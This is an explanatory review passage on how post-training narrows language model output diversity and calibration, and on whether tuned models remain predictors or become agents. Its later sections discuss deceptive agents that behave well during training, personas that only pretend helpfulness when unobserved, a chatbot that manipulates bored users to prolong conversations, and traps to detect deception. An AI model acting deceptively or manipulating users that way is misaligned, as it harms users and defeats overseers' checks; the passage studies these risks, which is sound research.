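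That method was fine-tuning on highly rated samples, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. This later post found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and a few RLHF models had higher entropy than base models.

SFT can cause collapse even though it has no reward to maximise. If raters give top marks to only one style of reply, the training examples will be narrow, and a model that matches them accurately will produce a narrow range of replies too.

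The outputs a model collapses to can also vary with the prompt, as they did for text-davinci-002, or be similar across prompts. When researchers rewarded a GPT model only for positive sentiment, its stories drifted towards wedding parties however they began.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions: Meta's Instruct model and three stages of the Tülu 3 recipe. West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, although 7 was their most common answer. Every tuned model favoured 7 more strongly, and its distance from an even spread, measured by the chi-squared statistic, was roughly ten or more times the base model's.

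When the models listed ten numbers at a time, the frequencies evened out, and three of the four tuned 70B models came closer to uniform than the base model did. They did this partly by avoiding repeats. A truly random list of ten contains about three repeats on average, and only about one in 650 contains none. The most common number of repeats was zero for every tuned model and three for both base models, which matches truly random lists.

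In some games, a predictable player is easy to beat. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that read their probabilities and countered their most likely move. On average, a player who chooses at random wins as many rounds of rock-paper-scissors as it loses, and escapes in six of every seven rounds of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

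| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

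The base models did best in every column but were still far from random. At hide-and-seek, SFT alone lowered the models' scores by 45 to 52 points, more than any later stage of the Tülu recipe did. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

Human raters compared four-line poems by three of the 70B models on four everyday topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant. Raters' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so preference training would tend to favour pleasant poems. The sample was small, with four contests and five poems per model.

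West and Potts tried to restore variety by raising the temperature of the tuned 8B models until their entropy at least matched the base model's, but the numbers these models generated were still further from uniform than the base model's. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Across the 14 models studied, a typical next-token distribution had a few very likely tokens and a long tail that mixed acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose one good token has a probability of 0.9, nine other good tokens have 0.01 each, and a thousand bad tokens share the last 0.01. A temperature of 2 raises the nine good tokens' combined share from 9% to 18%, but it raises the bad tokens' share from 1% to 63%.

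Any cutoff that excludes low-probability tokens either admits bad tokens or removes good ones, and the losses multiply at each step. If a strict cutoff removes a fifth of the acceptable continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the acceptable texts can still occur. Larger models ranked good tokens above bad ones only slightly more reliably than smaller ones. Even GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

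### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the same narrowing in ordinary text. Their branching factor is the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step:

branching factor = exp( entropy of the whole output / number of tokens )

A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller. The reduction was largest at the start of an output, where the branching factor fell from 12 to 1.2 in some cases. Sustained over five tokens, that drop would reduce the number of effective openings from about 249,000 to between two and three.

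The branching factor also tends to fall as an output gets longer, even in base models, so post-training isn't the only cause of narrowing. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued.

One hypothesis is that post-training mostly teaches a model to begin with stock phrases such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the base model already had. In a test of this, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, and the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word wherever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped, as we would expect if a tuned model behaves like a base model conditioned on such an opening. But the small model stepped in exactly where the base model was least certain, so the procedure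 may have caused some of the drop.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found a similar pattern in random choices. They gave models 100 lead-ins to each of 15 tasks, from the playful "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to the formal "According to my calculations, the number is". The base models' distributions varied widely with the lead-in. After SFT, nearly all the lead-ins produced the same distribution, which closely resembled the base model's distribution for one particular lead-in. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on that distribution's peaks.

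At least one of the 100 base distributions was likely to resemble the SFT model's by chance, so the match is weaker evidence than the loss of sensitivity to wording. The result also qualifies West and Potts's experiment, which used essentially one wording, because another wording might have made the same base model look much less random.

Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor of stories after each stage of training. The stage that reduced it most differed between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by only 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In a separate set of models, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and then either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it to 2.17.

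### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) investigated why the stages differ. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They tested the base model, three checkpoints from the Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. They also tested six RL-Zero models, which the developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

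The 15 tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 and removed any written reasoning. They converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured the average distance between the vectors. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

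| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data. All of Think's SFT examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but Instruct's examples also left out the written reasoning, and its SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%. The 38% loss is therefore a fall of 62 points followed by a recovery of 24. This recovery is some of the best evidence that SFT on broader data can restore variety.

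DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity Think had left and more than a third of what Instruct had left, so its smaller effect on Think isn't just because Think had less diversity to lose. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's outputs are already alike, the preferred and rejected responses are too similar for DPO to learn much from them. Think and Instruct ended with about the same diversity.

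On creative writing prompts, Think's stories became less varied in meaning, with semantic diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20, even though a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Its 16 stories amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. A judge model still preferred the tuned models' individual stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

On nearly every task, making Think answer without its written reasoning did not restore diversity, though it did reduce accuracy, especially on harder problems. Post-training had therefore changed the model's distribution over answers, and the written reasoning was not what made its answers similar.

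The RL-Zero runs kept 93% of the base model's diversity, even though they had no KL penalty. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that reward training causes collapse, because, as Dymetman showed, pass-or-fail rewards don't in themselves favour a single answer. The RL-Zero models also hadn't improved much, solving 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that barely changes accuracy can be expected to leave most of the variety too, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could reach Think's accuracy and still keep 93% of the base model's diversity.

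The Think and Instruct lines also had no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning, so the missing penalty does not explain why RL-Zero stayed varied. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, as we would expect if training amplifies answers that are already common. The kind of reward also made some difference. RL-Zero models kept 99% of their diversity when trained on following instructions and 88% when trained on code.

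### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Some loss of diversity is desirable. If a base model answers a problem 16 times and gets seven wrong, those seven answers may all differ, and a better model would produce none of them. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among all outputs and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. Suppose post-training lowers diversity from 0.30 to 0.10 among all outputs and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones. Half of the total loss then remains among correct answers, and the other half comes from removing errors.

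| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Researchers who call collapse harmful and those who see it as quality control can therefore both be right, depending on the task. Stories and questions about contested values have no answer key, so their outputs can't be split into correct and incorrect ones. On one set of values questions, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity, but the measure doesn't show which opinions disappeared.

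When a model's correct answers become less varied, repeated sampling also becomes less useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Taking the most common answer added 15 points for an RL-Zero model, but only 7 for Think without its reasoning, whose correct answers were half as varied.

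### Variety and the right frequencies

A model can produce varied outcomes with the wrong frequencies, so diversity doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose a model has to simulate draws from an urn with 70% red balls and 30% blue ones. The effective number of outcomes in the table is the exponential of the entropy, as in the branching factor.

| Model's share of red | Effective number of outcomes | Error in the share of red |
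|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 30 points |
| 70% | 1.84 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 30% | 1.84 | 40 points |

The most varied model is off by 20 points, and the model that reverses the colours has exactly the right amount of variety but a larger error than the collapsed model. Measuring distributional calibration therefore requires a known target, which a poem or a story doesn't have. Even the base model's variety can be a sign of miscalibration. On GSM8K, an average of about 8.5 of its 16 answers to each problem were correct, but the majority answer was right about 80% of the time. This looks like the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found when base models reason before answering.

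In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could reproduce known statistics from US population surveys, such as the rate of diabetes by age and income. They offered lettered answers, read the probability the model gave each letter, and averaged over different orders of the options. A score of 100 meant the model's distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the survey's, and 0 meant it was no better than a 50–50 guess or than giving the same certain answer for every group.

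The researchers compared base and tuned versions of five models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral, on 94 tasks. In every pair, the tuned version did at least as well as the base version overall, although the base version did better on some tasks. All the scores were low. The best tuned model averaged 17 when scored on the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, and 33 when asked to choose a probability range directly. Giving every group the national average would have scored 46 on a subset of these tasks.

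Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found the opposite when they compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, mostly of people's opinions and ratings. The tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. On a survey of global opinions, for example, Gemma's divergence from the real answers rose from 0.094 to 0.270 with tuning.

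Neither study gave the models solved examples for these tests, so that can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that many of the population questions concern uncommon outcomes, such as cocaine use. Suppose 15% of a group has diabetes. A base model that estimates 40% is wrong by 25 points, while an overconfident tuned model that estimates 1% is wrong by 14. Always answering "no" is wrong by 15, so the tuned model scores about 7 out of 100. The base model scores 0 because the benchmark turns every negative score into 0, which hides how far the worst models are from the truth. The opinion datasets have fewer one-sided answers, so overconfidence produces larger errors there. The population result is a real exception to the general pattern, but with scores this low it's weak evidence that tuning improves a model's knowledge of frequencies.

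### Ways to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, a user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this as a way around typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Preference training passes this bias on to the model.

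Asking for many answers seems to increase variety more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for every answer the model could think of. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 92.8% with the plain request. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%. The stated probabilities may also be wrong, as stated confidence often is, and the program's random draws would then reproduce the error. Models also avoid repeating themselves within a list, as West and Potts found, so a varied list isn't a random sample.

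Spectrum Tuning changes the training data instead. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks in which answers naturally vary, such as survey responses by different people, poems in a given form, and draws from a random distribution. Each training text describes a task and then lists many answers in random order. The model learns to predict the answers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which it minimises by matching the full distribution of answers before it has seen any and updating its estimate after each one.

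The researchers gave each model 22 tasks with many checkable answers and counted its different valid answers in 100 attempts. Without examples in the prompt, the three Spectrum-tuned models averaged 32 to 41. The base models rarely followed the task description, and the ordinary tuned models repeated themselves, so neither kind averaged more than 24.

On the seven datasets with known target frequencies, the Spectrum-tuned models were also closer to the targets than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally close in 10 and further away in one. On five multiple-choice datasets from other tasks, they had the lowest expected calibration error in 9 of 15 comparisons. The ordinary tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models on all five, but Llama's was better than its base model on four.

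These gains depend on data with the right spread. Plečko and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,500 invented life stories that matched survey data, which helped little. Spectrum-tuned models also do worse than ordinary tuned models on general benchmarks, and often fail to meet requirements such as "in five words". But Sorensen and colleagues got almost the same results when they started from tuned models instead of base models, so mode collapse is not permanent. This fits the recovery in Olmo 3's Instruct line.

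Preserving variety before reinforcement learning may be easier than restoring it afterwards. *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different kinds of answer on demand, so that reinforcement learning has a wider range of solutions to train on. In mathematics and code, this training avoided the collapse that followed ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Developers who have both the base and tuned versions of a model can also combine them without further training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, first compared the diversity and quality of each version's replies. In ten replies to the same open-ended request, Llama-3-8B gave 8.1 different answers on average and its tuned version gave 2.6. However, a reward model scored the tuned version's replies at 7.6 and the base model's at 1.3.

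BACo switches between a base model and a tuned model as it writes. In one version, the base model supplies the next token when its most likely choice has a probability below some threshold, since several continuations are then plausible. Otherwise, the tuned model supplies it. Another rule keeps the text coherent by having the tuned model supply punctuation and words such as "and". Raising the threshold makes the base model supply more of the text, and the outputs become more varied. On a combined measure of diversity and quality, the best version scored 21.3% higher than the strongest alternative that needed no retraining.

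BACo was designed for open-ended writing, and the frequencies of its outputs needn't match those of either the base model or the tuned model. If the tuned model supplies an opening that the base model would rarely write, the base model conditions everything it adds on that opening. Masking has the same drawback.

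## Arguments about whether steering turns a predictor into an agent

A predictor outputs a text because it is a likely continuation, while an agent outputs a text because of the effects it will have. Both can write the same sentence, so a model's output doesn't show which it is. Researchers typically treat a base model as a predictor with no goals of its own. They disagree about whether it remains one after post-training, especially after reinforcement learning. Lost calibration is much weaker evidence on this question than it may seem.

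### The simulator view

Before large language models, writers on AI safety mostly imagined AI as either an agent that pursues a goal or an oracle that answers questions truthfully. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), janus argued that a base model is neither, and proposed calling the model a "simulator" and the people and processes that appear in its text "simulacra". Given a question, a base model may answer correctly, answer as a confused person would, or add five more questions, depending on what kind of document the question seems to come from.

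The essay compares a base model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student sitting an exam, but the student's wrong answer doesn't show that the laws are bad at algebra. Likewise, a base model is a rule for extending text, and it can produce a villain who plots to rob a bank. The villain has that goal but the rule does not, since it will just as readily produce the detective who catches him or end the chapter before the robbery.

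Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, restate one of the essay's main claims as the prediction orthogonality hypothesis: a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill. janus adds that the skill can't exceed the model's own power. In Bereska and Gavves's example, a model writing an adventure story includes enemies, even though they harm the hero, because stories usually contain them.

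Pretraining also gives the model no incentive to steer events. Suppose the next word of a story is equally likely to be "storm" or "calm", and the average loss on the rest of the text is 3 after "storm" and 1 after "calm". An agent that wanted a low loss would push the story towards "calm", but a model in pretraining can't do this because the story is already written. If the model raises its probability for "calm" to 0.9, its average loss on that word rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and its average loss on the rest stays at 2. If the model instead wrote the story itself and training rewarded a low loss on the rest, the same change would cut that loss from 2 to 1.2. Reinforcement learning can create an incentive to steer because it scores text that the model has written.

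Pretraining does shape what the network computes at one word to help it predict later words, because predictions at later positions can use activations from earlier ones. However, this affects the network's internal computation and not which word comes next, so pretraining still doesn't reward the model for choosing text that is easier to predict.

### Objections to the simulator view

Critics object that a network can't be predicting text by simulating whoever wrote it. Suppose a file contains a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a password but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the password. To predict the password, a model would have to reverse the hash. Imitating the author's thoughts wouldn't help, because the author started with the password. These critics conclude that much of what a network does must be ordinary problem-solving.

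Defenders reply that the essay makes no claim about how the network works internally. On their reading, the simulation is the growing text, and the network only supplies the rule for each step. This reading answers the objection but makes the view less informative, because the same description fits almost any program that works in steps, including the chess program AlphaZero.

AlphaZero and a base model still differ under the simulator view. Given the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game, AlphaZero plays the move it rates highest, whereas a base model predicts the move Carlsen would play. The base model should play worse if it is given a beginner's game. If the simulator view is right, a base model's skill and apparent aims will therefore vary with the document it is continuing.

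A model trained on human text could still outperform humans, although some readers concluded that it never can. It can know more than any single author, and predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, as the password example shows.

### Cameras and observations

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop the idea of a predictor further in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They list many things a language model might be, from a loose collection of heuristics to a power-seeking agent, and ask how people could safely use a model that is a predictor.

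They describe a language model's training data as the output of a "camera". The camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into tokens. People write web pages, a program collects some of them, and developers filter the collection and split it into tokens. To predict what the camera will show, the model needs some representation of both the world and the camera.

A prompt can therefore only condition on what the camera shows. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional and illustrate it with a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture may look the same as before, so conditioning on a picture of the diamond does not guarantee that the diamond is there.

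Steering a model toward text that claims something is different from steering it toward text that is right. Hubinger and colleagues prompted text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned OpenAI model, with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It generated the claim that there is no single solution. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it generated the claim that the report presented a full solution. The second prompt made such a claim more likely, but that doesn't mean the text was the model's best attempt at a solution.

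A good predictor infers what probably caused the things it observes. An exceptionally strong chess game recorded in 1990 probably had human players, but one from 2022 almost certainly involved a computer. Asking a model for extremely good work can similarly lead it to predict that the author is an AI, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that some of the AIs it predicts would be harmful.

Suppose the model estimates that AIs write 1% of documents and that a tenth of those AIs are malicious. A brilliant proof appears in one in a million human documents and one in a thousand AI documents. If a page contains the proof, the odds that an AI wrote it are 0.01 × 0.001 to 0.99 × 0.000001, or about ten to one. The probability of a malicious author rises from 0.1% to about 9%. Better calibration wouldn't remove this risk, because 9% is the correct inference from those assumptions.

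A model doesn't have to be superhuman to give bad advice when it predicts what a malicious superintelligence would write. A person who tried hard to do the same would also be a bad source of advice. Predicting what harmful people would write creates a similar problem. If a prompt contains code with a concealed security flaw, whoever wrote it is more likely to be malicious, so an accurate continuation may contain more flaws.

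Hubinger and colleagues suggest prompting for work by humans in a world without advanced AI. This limits the model to what humans could plausibly produce. The approach depends on the model treating the prompt as a real observation, and a sufficiently strange prompt may look more like a prompt than a web page.

### How the steering methods compare

On this account, prompting is the steering method least likely to turn a predictor into an agent, because it doesn't change the weights. The model can still produce harmful text if the prompt suggests a harmful author.

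Supervised fine-tuning is nearly as safe as prompting when the examples resemble ordinary pretraining data, though Hubinger and colleagues see two exceptions. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training and can supply far more evidence about the desired document than fits in a prompt.

Training a model on its own outputs makes it more likely to predict text by AI authors, including itself. Such predictions can become self-fulfilling. When a model predicts its own next statement, there is no independent fact for the prediction to match, because whatever the model writes becomes the statement.

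The other exception is data that someone has selected for high reward. No ordinary process in the world produces such a collection, so there is no obvious "camera" (a process that records data from the world) whose output the model could be predicting. Hubinger and colleagues consider training on such data essentially the same as reinforcement learning.

That claim is too strong for a single round of pass-or-fail filtering, where the target is still the base model conditioned on passing the test. Repeated selection on a graded preference is more worrying. If raters keep confident answers twice as often as hesitant ones, each round doubles the odds of confidence in the next model. After ten rounds, the odds have risen by a factor of 1,024, even though the raters' preference hasn't changed.

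Activation steering is harder to classify. It doesn't change the weights, but it can produce activations that no text would cause, so the result may not correspond to conditioning on any document. However, Hubinger and colleagues would welcome tools that directly edit a model's internal picture of the world, for example by removing other AIs from it. Such a tool would condition the model on something closer to a fact than to an observation, but current steering vectors are much too crude to do this.

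### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Reinforcement learning can specify conditions that are hard to put into a prompt, such as "the reader finds this text helpful". Bereska and Gavves state without much argument that this training turns the simulator into an agent. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as an open question. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that a model trained with RLHF is still a predictor, and that the reward only determines how the base model's distribution is conditioned.

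If the hypothesis is true, developers can make the model safer by choosing a better condition. If training has instead produced an agent, a new condition may change the agent's surroundings but not its goal. The agent might also be deceptive, meaning it behaves well during training because this helps it keep or achieve some other goal.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. In one, training reuses the base model's machinery for predicting agents. To predict a chess player or a negotiator well, a network needs some ability to plan as that person would. If developers then reward helpfulness, the model at first predicts what a very helpful assistant would write. But it no longer needs to predict other people, or most facts about the assistant, so training could remove those abilities and leave a planner that directly chooses the network's outputs.

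The other failure depends on how much information the weights must store. A prompt gives the model its condition for free, whereas RLHF has to encode the condition in the weights. Suppose an exact description of the right kind of helpfulness takes 500 bits beyond what the base model already stores. An agent with a simple goal, plus a procedure for working out what raters reward, might take 300. If training favours simpler solutions, it could find the agent first, and during training the agent would earn the same reward. (These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.)

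The same reasoning explains why Hubinger and colleagues worry less about pretraining. Once a network has a good model of the world, the instruction to predict the next observation takes very little extra information to specify, so a deceptive agent has little or no advantage in simplicity. They add, however, that the predictor must also store how its camera works in unfamiliar situations, whereas a deceptive agent could work out what to output when it needed to.

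They consider the hypothesis more likely to hold if the result of training depends strongly on its starting point, because RLHF starts from a predictor. If training instead tends to find the simplest solution from any starting point, starting from a predictor does little to prevent it from producing an agent.

### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Mixing ordinary pretraining into RLHF might prevent training from reducing the predictor to a planner. The model would still have to predict text by many kinds of writers, such as cooks and poets, so it couldn't discard the mechanisms it uses to do so. A KL penalty has a similar effect, and with a suitable reward, the optimum of the penalized objective is a Bayesian update of the base model.

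However, both methods constrain the model's outputs but not the computation that produces them. An agent that benefits from looking like a predictor could satisfy both constraints. The KL penalty is also an average over prompts, so it can allow large changes in rare situations. Suppose the base model gives a certain action a probability of e⁻¹⁰, and the trained model always takes it on one prompt in 10,000. The divergence on that prompt is 10, which adds only 0.001 to the average.

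Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that an explicit penalty may not matter much in practice. In one set of experiments, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the base model but didn't improve the true reward. They suggest that stopping training early may restrain a model in much the same way. This was a reasonable guess for the RLHF of 2023, but it is less reassuring for RLVR runs that drop the penalty and train for longer. Still, some of these runs, such as the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, have stayed close to their base model in diversity.

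They also point to mode collapse as a difference between real RLHF models and the Bayesian optimum. But when β is small, that optimum can also put nearly all its probability on one answer, so a collapsed model may still be a conditioned predictor.

### One reward, several conditions

Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not get the condition they intended. Rewarding helpfulness could condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI", "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "the following text is helpful", because all three can earn the same reward during training.

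Suppose the base model assigns sincere helpers 20 times the probability it assigns pretenders in the relevant kind of document. If both would write every rewarded answer with the same probability, then by Bayes' rule the odds are still 20 to 1 after any amount of training. Only examples that one is more likely to write than the other can change the odds, and raters can't supply those if the pretender behaves differently only when nobody is checking.

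Hubinger and colleagues propose making the reward easier to interpret. A developer could ask people for the probability that a text has some clear property and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of inoffensive text. This makes the size of the update sensible, but the model could still learn to produce text that satisfies the people judging it but lacks the property.

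### What post-training might add

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), restates the simulator view for modern chatbots. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Most of a chatbot's behaviour would then follow from the Assistant's traits, including its goals.

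They are unsure how complete this explanation is, and describe a range of views about what else might be in the network.

| View | What post-training does | Where goals come from |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Changes the Assistant and perhaps adds simple filters | The simulated characters |
| Router | Also adds a mechanism that chooses between characters | The characters and the choosing mechanism |
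| Shoggoth | Leaves or creates an agent that plays the Assistant as a role | The network itself |

Some people depict a language model as a shoggoth, an alien monster, with the Assistant as its friendly mask. On this view, the network could stop acting as the Assistant and pursue its own goal.

The router is a less dramatic possibility, and probably more useful for thinking about experiments. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch from a cheerful character to a gossip when the user gets bored, and then to someone who needs comforting. None of these characters tries to prolong the conversation, but the system as a whole consistently prolongs it and adjusts when the user starts to leave, so its behaviour is goal-like.

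Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect most goals to belong to the characters. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. Second, post-training consists largely of conversations that a human-like character could plausibly have, so adapting an existing character is an easy way to earn the reward.

Hubinger and colleagues also start from the idea that training reuses machinery for modelling agents, but they worry that it will keep only the planning part. The outcome may depend on how much of the character the training tasks still require. Varied conversations require a personality, a style and some knowledge of people, while a long run of reinforcement learning on factory controls might require only the planner.

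Reinforcement learning can teach a network to pursue an outcome skilfully without drawing on an existing persona. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues therefore think much larger post-training runs could make the persona model less accurate, although they didn't notice it getting worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially. They also reject the strictest version of their view, that all fine-tuning is roughly conditioning, as somewhat too strong for the evidence.

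### Whether lost calibration is evidence of goals

Losing calibration does not show that a model has become an agent. The argument that it does holds that a base model is calibrated because it only predicts, so a model that has lost its calibration must be doing something else. The premise is roughly right for top answers on familiar questions, but "something else" includes many processes that don't involve goals.

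Reward tilting alone can make a model overconfident without making it pursue any outcome from one situation to the next. For example, it can produce a fixed, overconfident distribution over two trivia answers. In Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model, a higher temperature largely repaired the calibration, so most of the damage came from general sharpening rather than a lean towards particular outcomes.

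Miscalibration is weak evidence that a model has goals if models without goals are miscalibrated almost as often. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a tuned model has a goal of its own, and expects miscalibration in 95% of models with such goals and 90% of models without them. After finding that the model is miscalibrated, the researcher should raise that estimate only to 10.5%. The real rates must also be close if ordinary post-training nearly always causes overconfidence, as it did for all six models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison.

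Calibration can improve while training optimizes a model more strongly for a reward. RLVR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics because the model became more accurate. Anyone using ECE to detect goals would have concluded that the model had become less goal-directed.

Nearly any tuned model can be described as acting as if it were maximising a reward, so this description can't distinguish an agent from a predictor. The model's distribution is the optimum, with a KL penalty, for the implied reward that DPO uses. This applies equally to a model fine-tuned to imitate Victorian recipes.

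Good calibration is equally weak evidence that goals are absent. A calibrated predictor that continues a swindler's emails will write persuasive replies to the victim's doubts. If a program sends those replies, the victim may lose money just as if the network had that goal. An agent also needs accurate probabilities to plan, and a deceptive agent might report them honestly during training to earn a good score.

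### Results that would tell a predictor from an agent

Researchers therefore need tests in which a conditioned predictor and an agent would behave differently. *Agents vs Predictors: Concrete Differentiating Factors*, a follow-up to Hubinger and colleagues' paper, proposes the first three tests in this table. The other two follow from the definition of goal-like behaviour.

| Test | Conditioned predictor | Agent with its own goal |
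|---|---|---|
| Tell the model how most AIs of its kind behave | Behaviour shifts towards the description | Behaviour shifts less |
| Fill the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly | Bad behaviour becomes likely | Behaviour stays much the same |
| Set a trap that 1% of deceptive agents would fall for | About 1% of samples fall for it | Usually none do |
| Change the kind of document and the characters | The outcome changes with them | The same outcome keeps recurring |
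| Block the usual route to the outcome | Another route appears only if the character would look for one | Another route appears whoever the text is about |

One way to test whether a model is a predictor or an agent is to tell it how similar AIs behave and see whether its own behaviour shifts. A predictor's behaviour should shift, but so should that of an agent that wants to be helpful, since it may learn from what other helpful AIs do. The test is therefore more useful for ranking several models than for classifying one. It also fails if the model treats the information as false.

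The trap is meant to distinguish a predictor of deceptive agents from a single deceptive agent. The predictor assigns some probability to each kind of agent that fits the text, including kinds that would fall for the trap. If each sample had a 1% chance of falling for it, 500 independent samples would include at least one failure 99% of the time. A single deceptive agent that recognised the trap would avoid it in all 500, provided its behaviour didn't vary randomly.

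Prompting with examples of bad behaviour is the easiest test to run, but a predictor can keep producing good behaviour after many such examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, with the constants used earlier, a concept with prior log-odds of −4 becomes as likely as not after 16 examples. If post-training lowers the prior log-odds to −20, this takes 400 examples, more than three times as many as in the longest prompts in their experiment. Good behaviour after 100 bad examples could therefore come from an agent or from a predictor with a strong prior. Researchers would need to increase the number of examples and see whether a tipping point appears.

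Calibration can help with these tests if researchers record the direction of the errors. In the earlier example of a company that wants its chatbot to promote a hotel, the chatbot might estimate the chance that a given guest would prefer this hotel to a rival. One version of the model only gives more extreme probabilities, as if at a temperature of 0.5. Another adds 1 to the log-odds of any outcome that favours the hotel.

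| True chance that the guest prefers the hotel | Sharpened model | Model biased towards the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The two models look almost the same when the hotel is the likely favourite. When it isn't, the sharpened model becomes too confident in the rival, while the biased one still leans towards the hotel. ECE doesn't show this difference because it doesn't measure the direction of each error. But a steering vector can produce a constant lean like this, so the pattern is a reason to test for goals and doesn't establish that the model has one.

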